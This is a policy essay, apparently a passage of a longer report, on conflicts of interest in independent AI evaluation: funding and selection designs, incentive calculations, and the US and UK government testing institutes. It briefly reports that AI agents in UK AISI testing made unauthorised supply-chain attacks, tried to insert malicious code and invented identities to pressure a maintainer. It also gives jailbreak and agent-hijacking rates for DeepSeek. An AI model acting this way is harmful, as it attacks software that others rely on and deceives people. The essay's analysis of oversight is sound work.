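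An evaluator with eight two-way choices has 256 defensible ways to do its work, as calculated earlier. Fixing all eight choices in advance would leave only one. But evaluators need some flexibility, because they may not know which tools a new model needs until they have tried it. They could register the main test and threshold in advance, then label anything they add later as exploratory. METR did something similar with GPT-5.6 Sol when it applied its usual rule for cheating and also reported two alternatives.

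Publishing a plan could help a developer train for the test. An evaluator can avoid this by publishing only a cryptographic hash of the plan, a short code calculated from its text. Nobody can practically recover a detailed plan from the hash, but anyone who later receives the plan can recalculate the hash and confirm that the text hasn't changed. A dishonest evaluator could publish hashes of several plans and reveal only the most convenient one, so a register would need to allow one plan per engagement and record every change. It should also list engagements that never led to a report, or a developer could still hide an unwelcome evaluation.

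Transcripts are harder to release safely. Publishing them would let outsiders mark the answers again, but a developer could train its next model on the questions, and a successful biology transcript might contain instructions for causing harm. A discussion summary published by UK AISI describes the tension between being open about methods and keeping dangerous capabilities hard to reproduce. SecureBio adds "canary strings" to its tests, distinctive pieces of text that reveal when a test has leaked onto the internet. Developers can also use them to exclude leaked tests from training data, but doing so is voluntary. For the most dangerous material, showing full transcripts to a second team under confidentiality rules seems more sensible than publishing them.

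Blind grading means that the person marking an answer doesn't know which model or developer it came from. The best evidence again comes from medicine. In *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2012) found that in 21 trials with both blinded and unblinded assessors, the unblinded assessors exaggerated the treatment's effect, measured as an odds ratio, by 36% on average. To blind graders in an AI evaluation, the evaluator could remove the developer's name and mix in answers from other models, although a grader might still recognise a model's style. Blind grading wouldn't correct bias in the evaluator's choice of tests.

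A second team can expose such a bias if it uses its own methods, while an exact repeat mainly catches errors and invented results. Either way, it needs enough runs to tell a real disagreement from chance. Suppose that the first team reports unsafe behaviour in 5% of runs and the second in 10%. If each team did 400 runs, the standard error of the difference is:

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 400 + 0.10 × 0.90 / 400) ≈ 0.019, or 1.9 percentage points

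The five-point gap is about 2.7 times the standard error, so it would rarely happen by chance. With only 40 runs each, the standard error would be about 5.9 points, and the same gap could easily be due to chance. A developer can also prevent the check by refusing the second team access.

### Does disclosing a conflict improve advice?

The case for disclosure assumes that readers will adjust appropriately for an adviser's bias. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this assumption in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. They asked university students to estimate the value of coins in several jars after seeing each jar briefly from a distance. These estimators earned more for accurate answers. Other students acted as advisers, who could examine the jars closely and each suggested a value to an estimator.

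The researchers paid some advisers according to how accurate the estimator's answer was. They paid the rest according to how high it was, and told only some of the estimators about this conflict.

| Adviser's incentive | Average suggestion | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate estimate | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| A high estimate, without disclosure | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| A high estimate, with disclosure | $24.16 | $18.14 |

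Disclosure made the estimators more sceptical. The gap between the advice and their answers grew by $2.67, from $3.35 to $6.02. But advisers raised their suggestions by $4.00 when they knew that the estimator had been warned, so the average answer still rose by $1.33. Estimators earned less after disclosure, and advisers earned more. The researchers suggested that advisers may have exaggerated to offset the expected discount, or felt that it was acceptable to mislead an estimator who had been warned.

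Later experiments by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, reported in *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), found that disclosure can also backfire by making people feel more pressure to follow an adviser they now trust less, because rejecting the advice would seem like an accusation. The pressure was weaker when someone other than the adviser revealed the conflict, or when people could decide in private. A regulator reading an AI evaluation in private would probably feel little of this pressure, but a developer's safety team discussing results face to face with an evaluator might feel more.

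Disclosure works better when advisers can avoid the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest. Those who would have to disclose it were more likely to turn it down, which led to better advice. This suggests disclosure could help with conflicts that an evaluator can refuse, such as shares and consulting contracts, but it is less likely to help when evaluators depend on the developer for access.

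Church and Kuang (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, found that disclosure was more effective when the people receiving advice could punish a biased adviser. Unlike the anonymous students in the coin experiment, an AI evaluator can lose its reputation, so the experiment may overstate the danger of disclosure in AI evaluation, at least where readers can detect bias.

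Readers may also discount research with a disclosed conflict too heavily. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) sent doctors summaries of invented drug trials. The odds that doctors would be willing to prescribe a drug were about half as high when a drug company had funded the trial as when a public agency had. Doctors marked down company-funded trials even when the trials were rigorous.

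An evaluator that reports its conflicts fully could likewise be trusted less than one that reports nothing. Bak-Coleman could criticise METR over the job talks because METR had described them. A common checklist reduces this problem because readers can see which questions an evaluator left blank and ask why.

### Standards without anyone to check compliance

AEF-1 is voluntary, and evaluators fill in its checklist themselves. Medical journals show how much practice can differ from a standard that nearly everyone accepts. *COMPare* (Goldacre et al., 2019) compared 67 trials in five leading journals with the researchers' registered plans. All five journals had endorsed guidelines against changing outcomes without explanation, but in 58 of the trials, the researchers had left out planned outcomes or added new ones without saying so. Goldacre's team wrote to the journals about all 58, and the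 journals published only 23 of the letters.

Goldacre's team could find the violations because the plans were public, but an outsider who reads an AEF-1 checklist usually can't see the evaluator's contract, the redacted passages or the job offers. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that even a thorough audit card doesn't solve the problem of verifying its contents. Still, a written answer gives investigators a claim to check later.

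In the earlier worked example, softening a finding was worthwhile if the chance of exposure was below 12%. An unverified checklist would barely raise that chance, while a second team with access to the transcripts could raise it a lot. The AI Evaluator Forum itself wants conditions like AEF-1's to be "standardized, codified, and enforced". The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body that would accredit evaluators. Such a body could inspect a random sample of contracts and working notes without making them public.

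Even without inspections, a shared standard can strengthen evaluators' position in negotiations. A small nonprofit that asks for control over its report may look difficult, but if all its competitors ask for the same thing, the request becomes routine. A developer that dislikes AEF-1 can still decline and do its testing in-house, or hire the one evaluator willing to accept weaker terms. As Brundage told Fortune, "there's no one forcing them to work with third-party experts" (*Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, 2026).

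## Who should pay for and choose the evaluator?

A developer usually chooses its outside evaluator, often pays it, and can end the work. A reform can take away one of these powers and leave the others. METR, for example, takes no payment from Anthropic but can work there only with Anthropic's permission. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that not being paid by the company is only part of independence. An auditor may still worry that its business will "dry up" if it publishes an unfavourable report.

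Paying evaluators from a common fund does little to reduce the conflict of interest if each developer still chooses its own evaluator. In the earlier worked example, a critical report cost the evaluator 1.2 units on average because it reduced the chance of another contract worth 4 units. The evaluator would lose the same amount if a fund paid the 4 units, because the developer would still decide who received them.

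Even if someone else pays for and chooses the evaluator, a developer may be able to stop the evaluation by cutting off access. The table shows who would hold each of these powers under the main designs, and how a developer could still avoid an evaluator it disliked.

| Design | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | How the developer could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contract | Developer | Developer | Hire someone else next time |
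| Donations | Donors | Developer | Stop inviting the evaluator |
| Pooled fund | Developers jointly | The fund | Leave, if the fund is voluntary |
| Public funding | Taxpayers | Government | Refuse access, unless the law requires it |
| Licensed market | Developer | Developer, from an approved list | Switch to another licensed body |
| Insurance | Developer, through its premium | Insurer | Change insurer |
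| Bounties | Developer | Testers volunteer | Close the programme |
| Cross-testing | Each developer pays its own staff | Developers, by agreement | End the agreement |

### Donations and public money

An evaluator funded by donations doesn't need the developer's fee. According to CNBC, METR and other nonprofits plan to use their own funds to try out parts of embedded evaluation, in which evaluators work inside the company. But foundations then decide which evaluators can afford this work, and the developer decides which of those to admit. Koivula and Tlaie argued in July 2025 that donations were too unpredictable and too small to support the field. METR's $71 million in commitments weakens the objection about size, at least for METR, but smaller evaluators may have more trouble finding donors.

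Bak-Coleman points out that AEF-1 also allows an evaluator's donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Evaluators could ask their largest donors to declare these investments, but developers would still be able to choose their evaluators.

Public funding could replace both developers' fees and donors' gifts. If a government also chose the evaluator, the developer would lose two of its three powers, paying the evaluator and choosing it. But the evaluator would then depend on the government's next budget, and on officials who may want their country's AI companies to succeed.

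A government can also choose a private evaluator instead of running the tests itself. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* reports that in February 2025 the institute, CAISI's predecessor, made Scale AI the first outside company authorised to test models on its behalf. The two would develop the criteria together. Developers could choose whether to take part and whether to share their results with the institute, so they could withhold bad ones. Four months later, Meta bought a 49% stake in Scale. A government that chooses evaluators therefore needs to keep checking who owns them and to have the power to drop one whose ownership changes.

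### A fund that pays and chooses

Koivula and Tlaie propose an "AI Assessment Fund" that would select the evaluators as well as pay them. Each leading company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which includes spending on data centres and chips. They gave a range of $19 billion to $100 billion for the top companies' capital spending, so a company would pay between:

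0.0005 × $19 billion = $9.5 million, and 0.0005 × $100 billion = $50 million

They compare these sums to what large American companies pay for a financial audit. The contributions would grow as companies invested more. But a developer that rents its computing power instead of building data centres may have little capital spending, so it could pay much less than a rival training similar models. A levy on all spending on computing power would be harder to avoid.

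An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from companies and civil society groups. This would help with competition law, since rivals that pool money and make decisions together can be accused of collusion. The Frontier Model Forum would bring the founding companies together and provide the initial money, perhaps by expanding its AI Safety Fund, which an outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, originally managed.

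To qualify, evaluators would need good security and a record of successful red-teaming. The fund would approve a set of methods and update it as the technology changed. An evaluator would have to stop working with a developer after a set period, much as auditors of UK-listed companies must. Koivula and Tlaie also want a protected way for evaluators to report interference, and penalties for companies that retaliate.

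The fund would stop a developer from rewarding a particular evaluator, but it could shift some of the pressure to the fund's managers. They would need companies to keep contributing, so they might avoid choosing an evaluator that a large contributor disliked. A voluntary fund with five equal contributors would lose a fifth of its income if one left, and the threat of expulsion would do little to deter a company that already wanted to leave. A compulsory levy, like the one that pays for the American board that inspects financial auditors, would be much safer.

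In their Federation of American Scientists memo, Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to developers. Industry fees would pay for the work. Siegel Singh told Jefferson Public Radio that AI audits could repeat the mistakes of the bond-rating business, in which sellers shopped for the ratings they wanted. She thinks companies and governments should pool money to pay evaluators. The clearinghouse's power to assign auditors is at least as important as the pooling, because bond sellers could have shopped for ratings just as easily if the money had come from a common fund.

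However, the fee system in the memo is opt-in. Developers that expect a good result have more reason to join, so the ones that most need an audit could stay out. Customers might distrust a company that refused to join, but only if most of its competitors had joined.

### Anthropic's payment to Accenture

Anthropic also says it wants the money to come from pooled or government sources in the long term. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says there is "no settled system for funding independent evaluation". For now, according to CNBC, the company will pay for Accenture's work directly because the work is important and urgent.

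Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation. For Anthropic, that averages $200 million a year, 4 to 20 times what Koivula and Tlaie would ask a leading company to contribute to their fund. Cost is therefore unlikely to stop Anthropic from pooling its money with other companies. But it would still need competitors to join and someone to run the fund, and setting up an institution takes longer than signing a contract.

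Accenture also has a large commercial relationship with Anthropic, the company it will evaluate. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that no organisation has a larger deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, than Accenture. In a letter published the day the partnership was announced, the AI Evaluator Forum called for embedded evaluators to have no "other significant commercial business" with the companies they assess. Accenture appears to fail this condition, and paying it for the evaluation through a pooled fund would not remove its other business with Anthropic.

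Anthropic later published its own conditions in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), writing that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Accenture is big enough to survive without Anthropic's fees, so its dependence is debatable, but it could still want to protect the relationship. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that experts are also concerned about Anthropic and OpenAI choosing their own reviewers, a problem that applies to METR as well as Accenture.

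### A market of licensed verifiers

In 2023, Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed instead that governments license private bodies to oversee AI developers. A government would decide what results it wanted, such as a maximum acceptable risk of a certain kind of harm, and developers would have to pay one of the licensed bodies to make sure they achieved them. Supporters argue that private specialists understand the technology better than legislators do, and that competition would push them to find better and cheaper ways of checking safety.

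Fathom, a nonprofit, promotes a voluntary version. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes licensed independent verification organisations (IVOs) that compete to check AI systems against government standards. A developer that passes gets a mark of trust and more legal certainty. *Liability for misuse of models* summarises a related proposal by the policy writer Dean Ball, which would protect certified developers from paying compensation when customers misuse their models. Such protection could persuade reluctant developers to join, but it also gives them another reason to look for a certificate that is easy to get.

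The government's licence is supposed to prevent IVOs from competing to be the most lenient. An IVO can lose its licence, and with it all its business, if the developers it approves don't meet the required standards. Suppose the licence is worth 50 units to an IVO, and being lenient would attract clients worth another 5. Leniency would not be worthwhile if it raised the chance of losing the licence by more than 10 percentage points (5 / 50).

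Scholl doubts that the threat would be strong enough. He expects IVOs to do the minimum the government requires and compete on speed and cost, because a developer could take its business elsewhere if an IVO did more. The US government had certified the credit-rating agencies too, and that didn't stop banks from shopping for top ratings before the 2008 crisis.

Scholl also thinks Fathom weakened the original proposal. Hadfield and Clark would let a private regulator impose meaningful penalties on a developer without losing the developer's fees. He argues that an IVO can't do this in Fathom's version, so its main sanction is to refuse a certificate, which risks losing the client.

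Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, accepts that evaluators can become dependent on large developers. He told CNBC that without government oversight they might "start rubber-stamping stuff" to keep their clients happy. In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (2026), he and Hadfield also argued that requiring independent verification would create a new profession. More engineers and auditors would then work outside the AI companies, which might make each evaluator less reliant on one client.

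This is a reasonable answer if the government can tell a strict IVO from a lenient one. But officials would find that difficult, as customers do, because a lenient IVO could go many years without approving a model that caused a disaster. The government would need to inspect IVOs' work or repeat some of their tests, and be willing to close a failing IVO even if few others could replace it.

Assigning IVOs at random would stop developers from choosing the most lenient one. Scholl objects that it would also destroy the competition meant to improve IVOs' methods. As a possible compromise, the government could give more assignments to IVOs whose past work held up best when repeated. IVOs would then compete on accuracy, and developers' opinions of them wouldn't affect how many assignments they got.

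### Insurers

An insurer has a reason to want an accurate audit, because it loses money if it underestimates a risk. For this reason, AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* recommends requiring developers to buy liability insurance. The insurer would choose an evaluator or do the evaluation itself, and would charge careless developers higher premiums.

The developer would still choose its insurer, and an insurer hoping to win customers might ask fewer questions. Unlike a rating agency, however, the insurer would have to pay claims if it was wrong. This is the main attraction of insurance, but the incentive is weaker for the largest disasters because the policy caps the insurer's losses. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm, and the policy pays at most $1 billion. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the insurer's expected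 loss is only $1 million. A $5 million audit that halved the risk would prevent $50 million of expected harm, but the insurer wouldn't buy it because it would save the insurer only $500,000 on average.

Insurers also have little past data to set prices with. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the American think tank CSIS, describes insurers writing AI exclusions into their policies. It recommends a national database of AI incidents, licensed IVOs and a government backstop for catastrophes too large for private insurers. Freedman and Hadfield likewise think insurers need trusted verifiers before they can cover catastrophic AI risks. If so, insurance can't simply replace independent evaluators, and someone still has to decide who pays them and who chooses them.

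Even an insurer with money at stake may prefer not to know about a fault. *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, in Insurance Thought Leadership, draws on its writer's experience in cyber insurance, where an insurer could be sued if it scanned a client's network, found a weakness and did nothing about it. Clients were also reluctant to share internal data in case the insurer used it to dispute a claim. AI developers have more valuable secrets and would probably be at least as reluctant.

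Some companies, such as the start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), combine insurance with certification. AIUC is led by Rune Kvist, who joined Anthropic in 2022 as an early product employee, according to Upstarts Media. A certifier that also insures its clients has more reason to be careful than one that only collects a fee, but it can still profit from certificates that rarely lead to claims. An AIUC employee, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, asked whether such checks would reduce harm or turn into "box-ticking exercises".

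Trout (2024) proposed a mixture of insurance and a levy, in which developers would have to pay a government programme a risk-based fee for each training run. Independent experts would study the risks and do safety research. Trout recommends basing the fee on "effective compute", which broadly means computing power adjusted for improvements in efficiency. A developer couldn't avoid a strict evaluator by changing insurer. But if the fee depended only on computing power, careful and careless developers would pay the same for similar training runs, so the fee would also need to reflect evaluations.

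### Bounties

Bounties give testers no financial reason to be lenient, since they earn more by finding more flaws. *Using Market Design to Improve Red Teaming of Generative AI Models*, by Rehse, Valet and Walter, proposes a design that separates the testers, who look for flaws, from independent validators, who decide whether each of the model's answers is harmful and how serious the harm is. An organiser recruits both groups and gives them access to the model. Testers earn more for harmful flaws and for new ones, which discourages them from all reporting the same trick.

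The developer would pay for all this. A developer with a badly made model would pay more in rewards, so it would have a reason to fix faults before the testers arrived. It would also have a reason to argue that the faults were minor, but the validators would decide how serious they were.

Rehse and colleagues say every other party should be independent of the developer, yet in their design the developer commissions the organiser. An organiser that wanted more work from the developer could set low rewards, recruit less skilled testers or define harm narrowly. A regulator or pooled fund could avoid this by hiring the organiser in the developer's place.

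Bounties also steer testers towards faults that are easy to prove. A tester who spends $5,000 worth of time pursuing a $20,000 reward needs at least a 25% chance of success to break even, so many would rationally ignore a serious flaw that was harder to find. Nobody could then tell whether an unclaimed reward meant that the model was safe or that few people had tried. Rehse and colleagues want organisers to measure the effort needed to make a model misbehave, which would help if testers also recorded their failed attempts. Bounties suit red-teaming better than auditing, because they give outsiders no reason to check whether the developer followed its own safety policy.

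### Developers testing each other

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. A rival developer has the staff, computing power and technical knowledge that small evaluators often lack, and it doesn't need the other company's fees. It may also be keen to find faults that the other company missed.

A competitor that tests a company's AI system could gain customers by exaggerating its faults. But if two companies expect to test each other again, each has a reason to be lenient so that the other will be lenient in return. Both may also benefit from convincing governments that companies can supervise themselves. Which pressure is stronger probably depends on whether the companies worry more about losing customers to each other or about new regulation.

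When developers test each other's models, a third party could reduce the risk of traded favours by arranging the tests in a ring, so that no developer tests the company testing it. With five developers, A would test B, B would test C, and so on, until E tested A. Trade secrets would remain a serious obstacle, because developers have good reason to keep the internal workings of unreleased models from competitors. Cross-tests are therefore more useful as an extra way to find faults in released models than as a substitute for an audit.

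### Five developers and three evaluators

Suppose a pooled fund also chose evaluators by lot and repeated some of their work. In this example, whose numbers are again invented, five developers each pay a levy of $10 million a year, giving the fund $50 million. Each developer releases four major models a year, so the fund orders 20 evaluations at $2 million each. Repeating a tenth of the tests costs about another $4 million, which leaves $6 million to run the fund.

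For each model, the fund chooses one of three evaluators at random. An evaluator has a one-in-three chance of testing the developer's next model whether its last report was mild or critical. The loss of 1.2 units from a critical report therefore falls to zero:

(1/3 − 1/3) × 4 = 0

Even with random assignment, evaluators could have other rewards for softening a report. Suppose the person leading the evaluation hopes for a job at the developer worth 10 units, and a critical report makes an offer 5 percentage points less likely. Softening the report would then be worth 0.5 units (0.05 × 10) under random assignment, and 1.7 units if the developer also controlled the next contract.

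As in the original example, the evaluator loses 10 units if somebody exposes the softening. Without repeated tests, suppose the chance of this is only 2%. If the evaluator has softened the result of one test, the fund has a 10% chance of repeating that test, and a second team would notice the difference 80% of the time. The repeats alone would catch the evaluator 8% of the time, and the total chance of exposure would be:

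1 − (0.98 × 0.92) ≈ 0.10, or 10%

| Arrangement | Softening pays if the chance of exposure is below | Chance of exposure | Does softening pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses, no repeats | 17% | 2% | Yes |
| Developer chooses, a tenth repeated | 17% | 10% | Yes |
| Fund chooses by lot, no repeats | 5% | 2% | Yes |
| Fund chooses by lot, a tenth repeated | 5% | 10% | No |

In this example, random assignment and repeated tests work only when used together. Together they are also more effective against an evaluator that softens many results. If it softened five tests, the repeated tests would have a 34% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.92^5). But if a critical report made the job offer 10 percentage points less likely instead of 5, even both measures together would barely deter an evaluator from softening a single test.

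Random assignment could also weaken the penalty for being caught. An evaluator whose work comes from a lottery doesn't lose clients when its reputation suffers, so the fund would have to remove it from the draw. The fund would need to investigate first, because honest AI evaluators can disagree more easily than Gujarat's pollution auditors could.

A pool of three evaluators is also very small. Over four models, a developer would have an 80% chance of meeting any particular evaluator at least once (1 − (2/3)^4), so both sides would expect to deal with each other. The evaluators would probably also have to repeat one another's tests, and each might go easy on the others in the hope of the same treatment. The fund could use some of its money to train new evaluators, but that would take years.

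Hopes of a future job are harder to deal with. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator whose sister works at the company he is testing and offers him a job there at four times his salary during the evaluation. A lottery wouldn't reduce the value of her offer. The fund could impose a cooling-off period, although it might have to pay evaluators more to accept one.

Repeating an evaluation exactly mainly catches false scores, so the fund could also occasionally ask a second evaluator to plan its own evaluation and write its conclusions before seeing the first report.

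Finally, the fund would need rules to prevent developers from gaming the draw. If a developer could withdraw a model and resubmit it once for a new draw, its chance of getting its favourite evaluator would rise from 33% to 56% (1 − (2/3)^2). The fund could prevent this by keeping the same evaluator on the model until that evaluator had published a report. However, a voluntary fund still couldn't make a developer hand over the model.

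## Are government evaluators free of these conflicts?

Government evaluators don't need fees from developers, and a government could pass a law requiring developers to hand over their models. Neither Britain nor the United States has passed such a law, so their testing institutes still depend on developers for access. The institutes also answer to politicians who want their country's AI industry to succeed.

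### What public testing changes

Taxpayers fund public evaluators, so a developer can't punish one by taking its business elsewhere. If the evaluator in the earlier worked example were publicly funded, it would lose nothing by publishing a critical report.

Governments also have classified expertise. Testing whether a model could help build a chemical or nuclear weapon requires knowing which steps are difficult, and much of that knowledge is secret. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes how CAISI, the American institute, can test models in classified settings with specialists from across the government. Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. By May 2026, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

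A government can also act on what its evaluators learn. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that in June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic, and that the company's Fable and Mythos models went offline. CAISI, which is part of Lutnick's department, had apparently tested the model a few days earlier. But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI's results had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a struggle between the president's advisers. In a letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), senators later asked the administration to explain its standards for limiting access to models.

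### Access and publication

UK AISI has no regulatory powers. Its *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "ongoing voluntary collaborations". eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reported in August 2026 that Britain had not announced compulsory testing. When Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public in April, UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Anthropic could have refused to share it, so UK AISI has some of the same reasons as METR to stay on good terms with the company.

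Relying on voluntary access hasn't stopped UK AISI from publishing unflattering results, though outsiders can't tell what it has left out. In September 2026, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often in simulations than earlier OpenAI models did. A month earlier, it had disclosed that during its own testing, AI agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure the project's maintainer (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*).

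CAISI's access also depends on voluntary agreements. In May 2026, it announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its older partnerships to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directions and the president's AI Action Plan. The agreements cover testing before and after release. NIST's announcement doesn't mention a minimum testing period or a right to publish. Later that month, according to Transformer, the Commerce Department removed the section of its website describing the agreements, without explanation.

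Voluntary testing may also be less voluntary in the United States than in the United Kingdom, because a developer that needs the Commerce Department's permission to export its models or obtain chips could find it awkward to refuse the department's own testers.

In June 2026, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government put a new executive order into effect, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI still published a joint assessment of a Chinese model with UK AISI in July. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models in August but hadn't released the text by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In November, Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that CAISI,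 by then renamed CAISSI, had stopped publishing its research.

### Conflicts within government

The Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth, which could put it at odds with an institute that finds faults in American products. When Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute as CAISI in 2025, he said it would "evaluate and enhance US innovation", according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. An evaluator whose job includes enhancing an industry has a reason to go easy on it. The British institute also belongs to a department responsible for innovation, but it has less national industry to protect because few of the leading developers it tests are British.

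Governments also buy the models they test. In 2025, the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four leading developers. A buyer has good reason to want accurate results in private, but an official who has just chosen a model may not want the public to hear that it is unsafe. A government can also fall out with a developer. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to ARY News' *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position*. An evaluator in the same government might feel pressure to judge such a company harshly.

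President Trump has also spoken favorably of the government acquiring stakes in AI companies, an idea the Congressional Research Service examines in *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). Owning part of a developer would give the government the same conflict of interest as an evaluator who holds shares in it.

Political direction is the most visible of these problems. CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, lost the job in April 2026 after four days. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, the Washington Post reported that the White House had realised he used to work for Anthropic. A Commerce Department official said only that the department had decided to go in another direction (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and the head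 of NIST has been filling in since.

In November, two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that CAISI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more attention and money. It needs the money, since its regular budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's. Nobody has shown that officials changed a CAISI finding, but if they could block publication, they could suppress a finding without changing it.

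Public evaluators also recruit from the companies they test, for the same reason private ones do. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, once led alignment work at OpenAI, and UK AISI hired leaders from DeepMind in its first months. Burns had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. An ordinary conflict-of-interest rule would have treated the two jobs alike, so if the Post is right, his removal had more to do with the administration's quarrel with Anthropic than with protecting CAISI's independence.

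CAISI can also inherit conflicts from its private partners. In October 2026, Scale AI released 600 chemistry questions, the first benchmark from its partnership with CAISI (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*). Scale told FedScoop it was important that models had never seen the questions. But Meta, which part-owns Scale, makes models that CAISI might want to test with those questions.

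### The DeepSeek evaluation

CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, shows how national interest can affect a report even if the measurements are sound. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. Some were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and federal agencies. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives these main results:

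| Subject | Finding |
|---|---|
| Software engineering and hacking | The best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model |
| Cost | One American model cost 35% less on average for similar performance |
| Jailbreaking, or tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards | DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models |
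| Hijacking of agents | Agents using that DeepSeek model were 12 times more likely to follow an attacker's instructions |
| Political content | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives |

Lutnick called this an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it was clear that "American AI dominates". The government had also chosen the subject, directing CAISI in its AI Action Plan to study Chinese models, including how closely they followed the Communist Party's views. NIST describes no matching test of whether American models repeat misleading claims by the US government. The cost comparison used only one American model, so it doesn't show that American models were generally cheaper. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* pointed out that CAISI hadn't tested DeepSeek's newest model, V3.2, but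 that model had only just come out, so the evaluators can hardly be blamed for missing it.

The security findings are easier to defend. CAISI used DeepSeek's most secure model for them, the choice most favorable to DeepSeek, and the gap between 94% and 8% is too large for small differences in method to explain. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models and try the jailbreaks. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that the evaluators described their findings as preliminary and limited to the areas they tested. The boldest claims came from someone other than the people who did the work, as with HireVue's press release.

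Budd (2026), a Republican senator, cited the evaluation in a letter to the White House about CAISI's work, and his office called for the centre to resume publishing. He argued that such research makes American AI more competitive. His argument is a reason to value CAISI's reports, but it won't reassure anyone who suspects that national interest shapes them.

CAISI has since evaluated several other Chinese models. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, from November 2025, it judged Moonshot AI's model the most capable from China at its release but still behind the American leaders. Its April 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro was more mixed, as these scores from NIST show:

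| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming, public) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (programming, private) | 78% | 60% | 44% |

CAISI published results from two tests on which DeepSeek's model beat Anthropic's, which an agency set on flattering American companies probably would not have done. The programming results are harder to interpret. DeepSeek's model trailed GPT-5.5 by 7 percentage points on the public test and by 34 on PortBench, a secret test that CAISI built. The public questions may have been in DeepSeek's training data, or PortBench may suit the American models better. Outsiders can't find out which explanation is right without seeing PortBench.

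CAISI and UK AISI jointly assessed Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026 and found that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive hacking. Bias is less of a concern here because two governments did the work, although they are close allies. The next month, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained that CAISI had stopped publishing results on Chinese models' propaganda and censorship.

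CAISI's choice of what to publish may mislead readers more than any of its scores. The latest model assessments on NIST's news page all cover Chinese models. Transformer, meanwhile, found that developers' reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several weaknesses found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. An innocent explanation is that CAISI can download many Chinese models without permission, while American developers share unreleased models in confidence. Even so, readers would learn much more about the faults of Chinese models than American ones.

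### Who would look for loyalty to the government?

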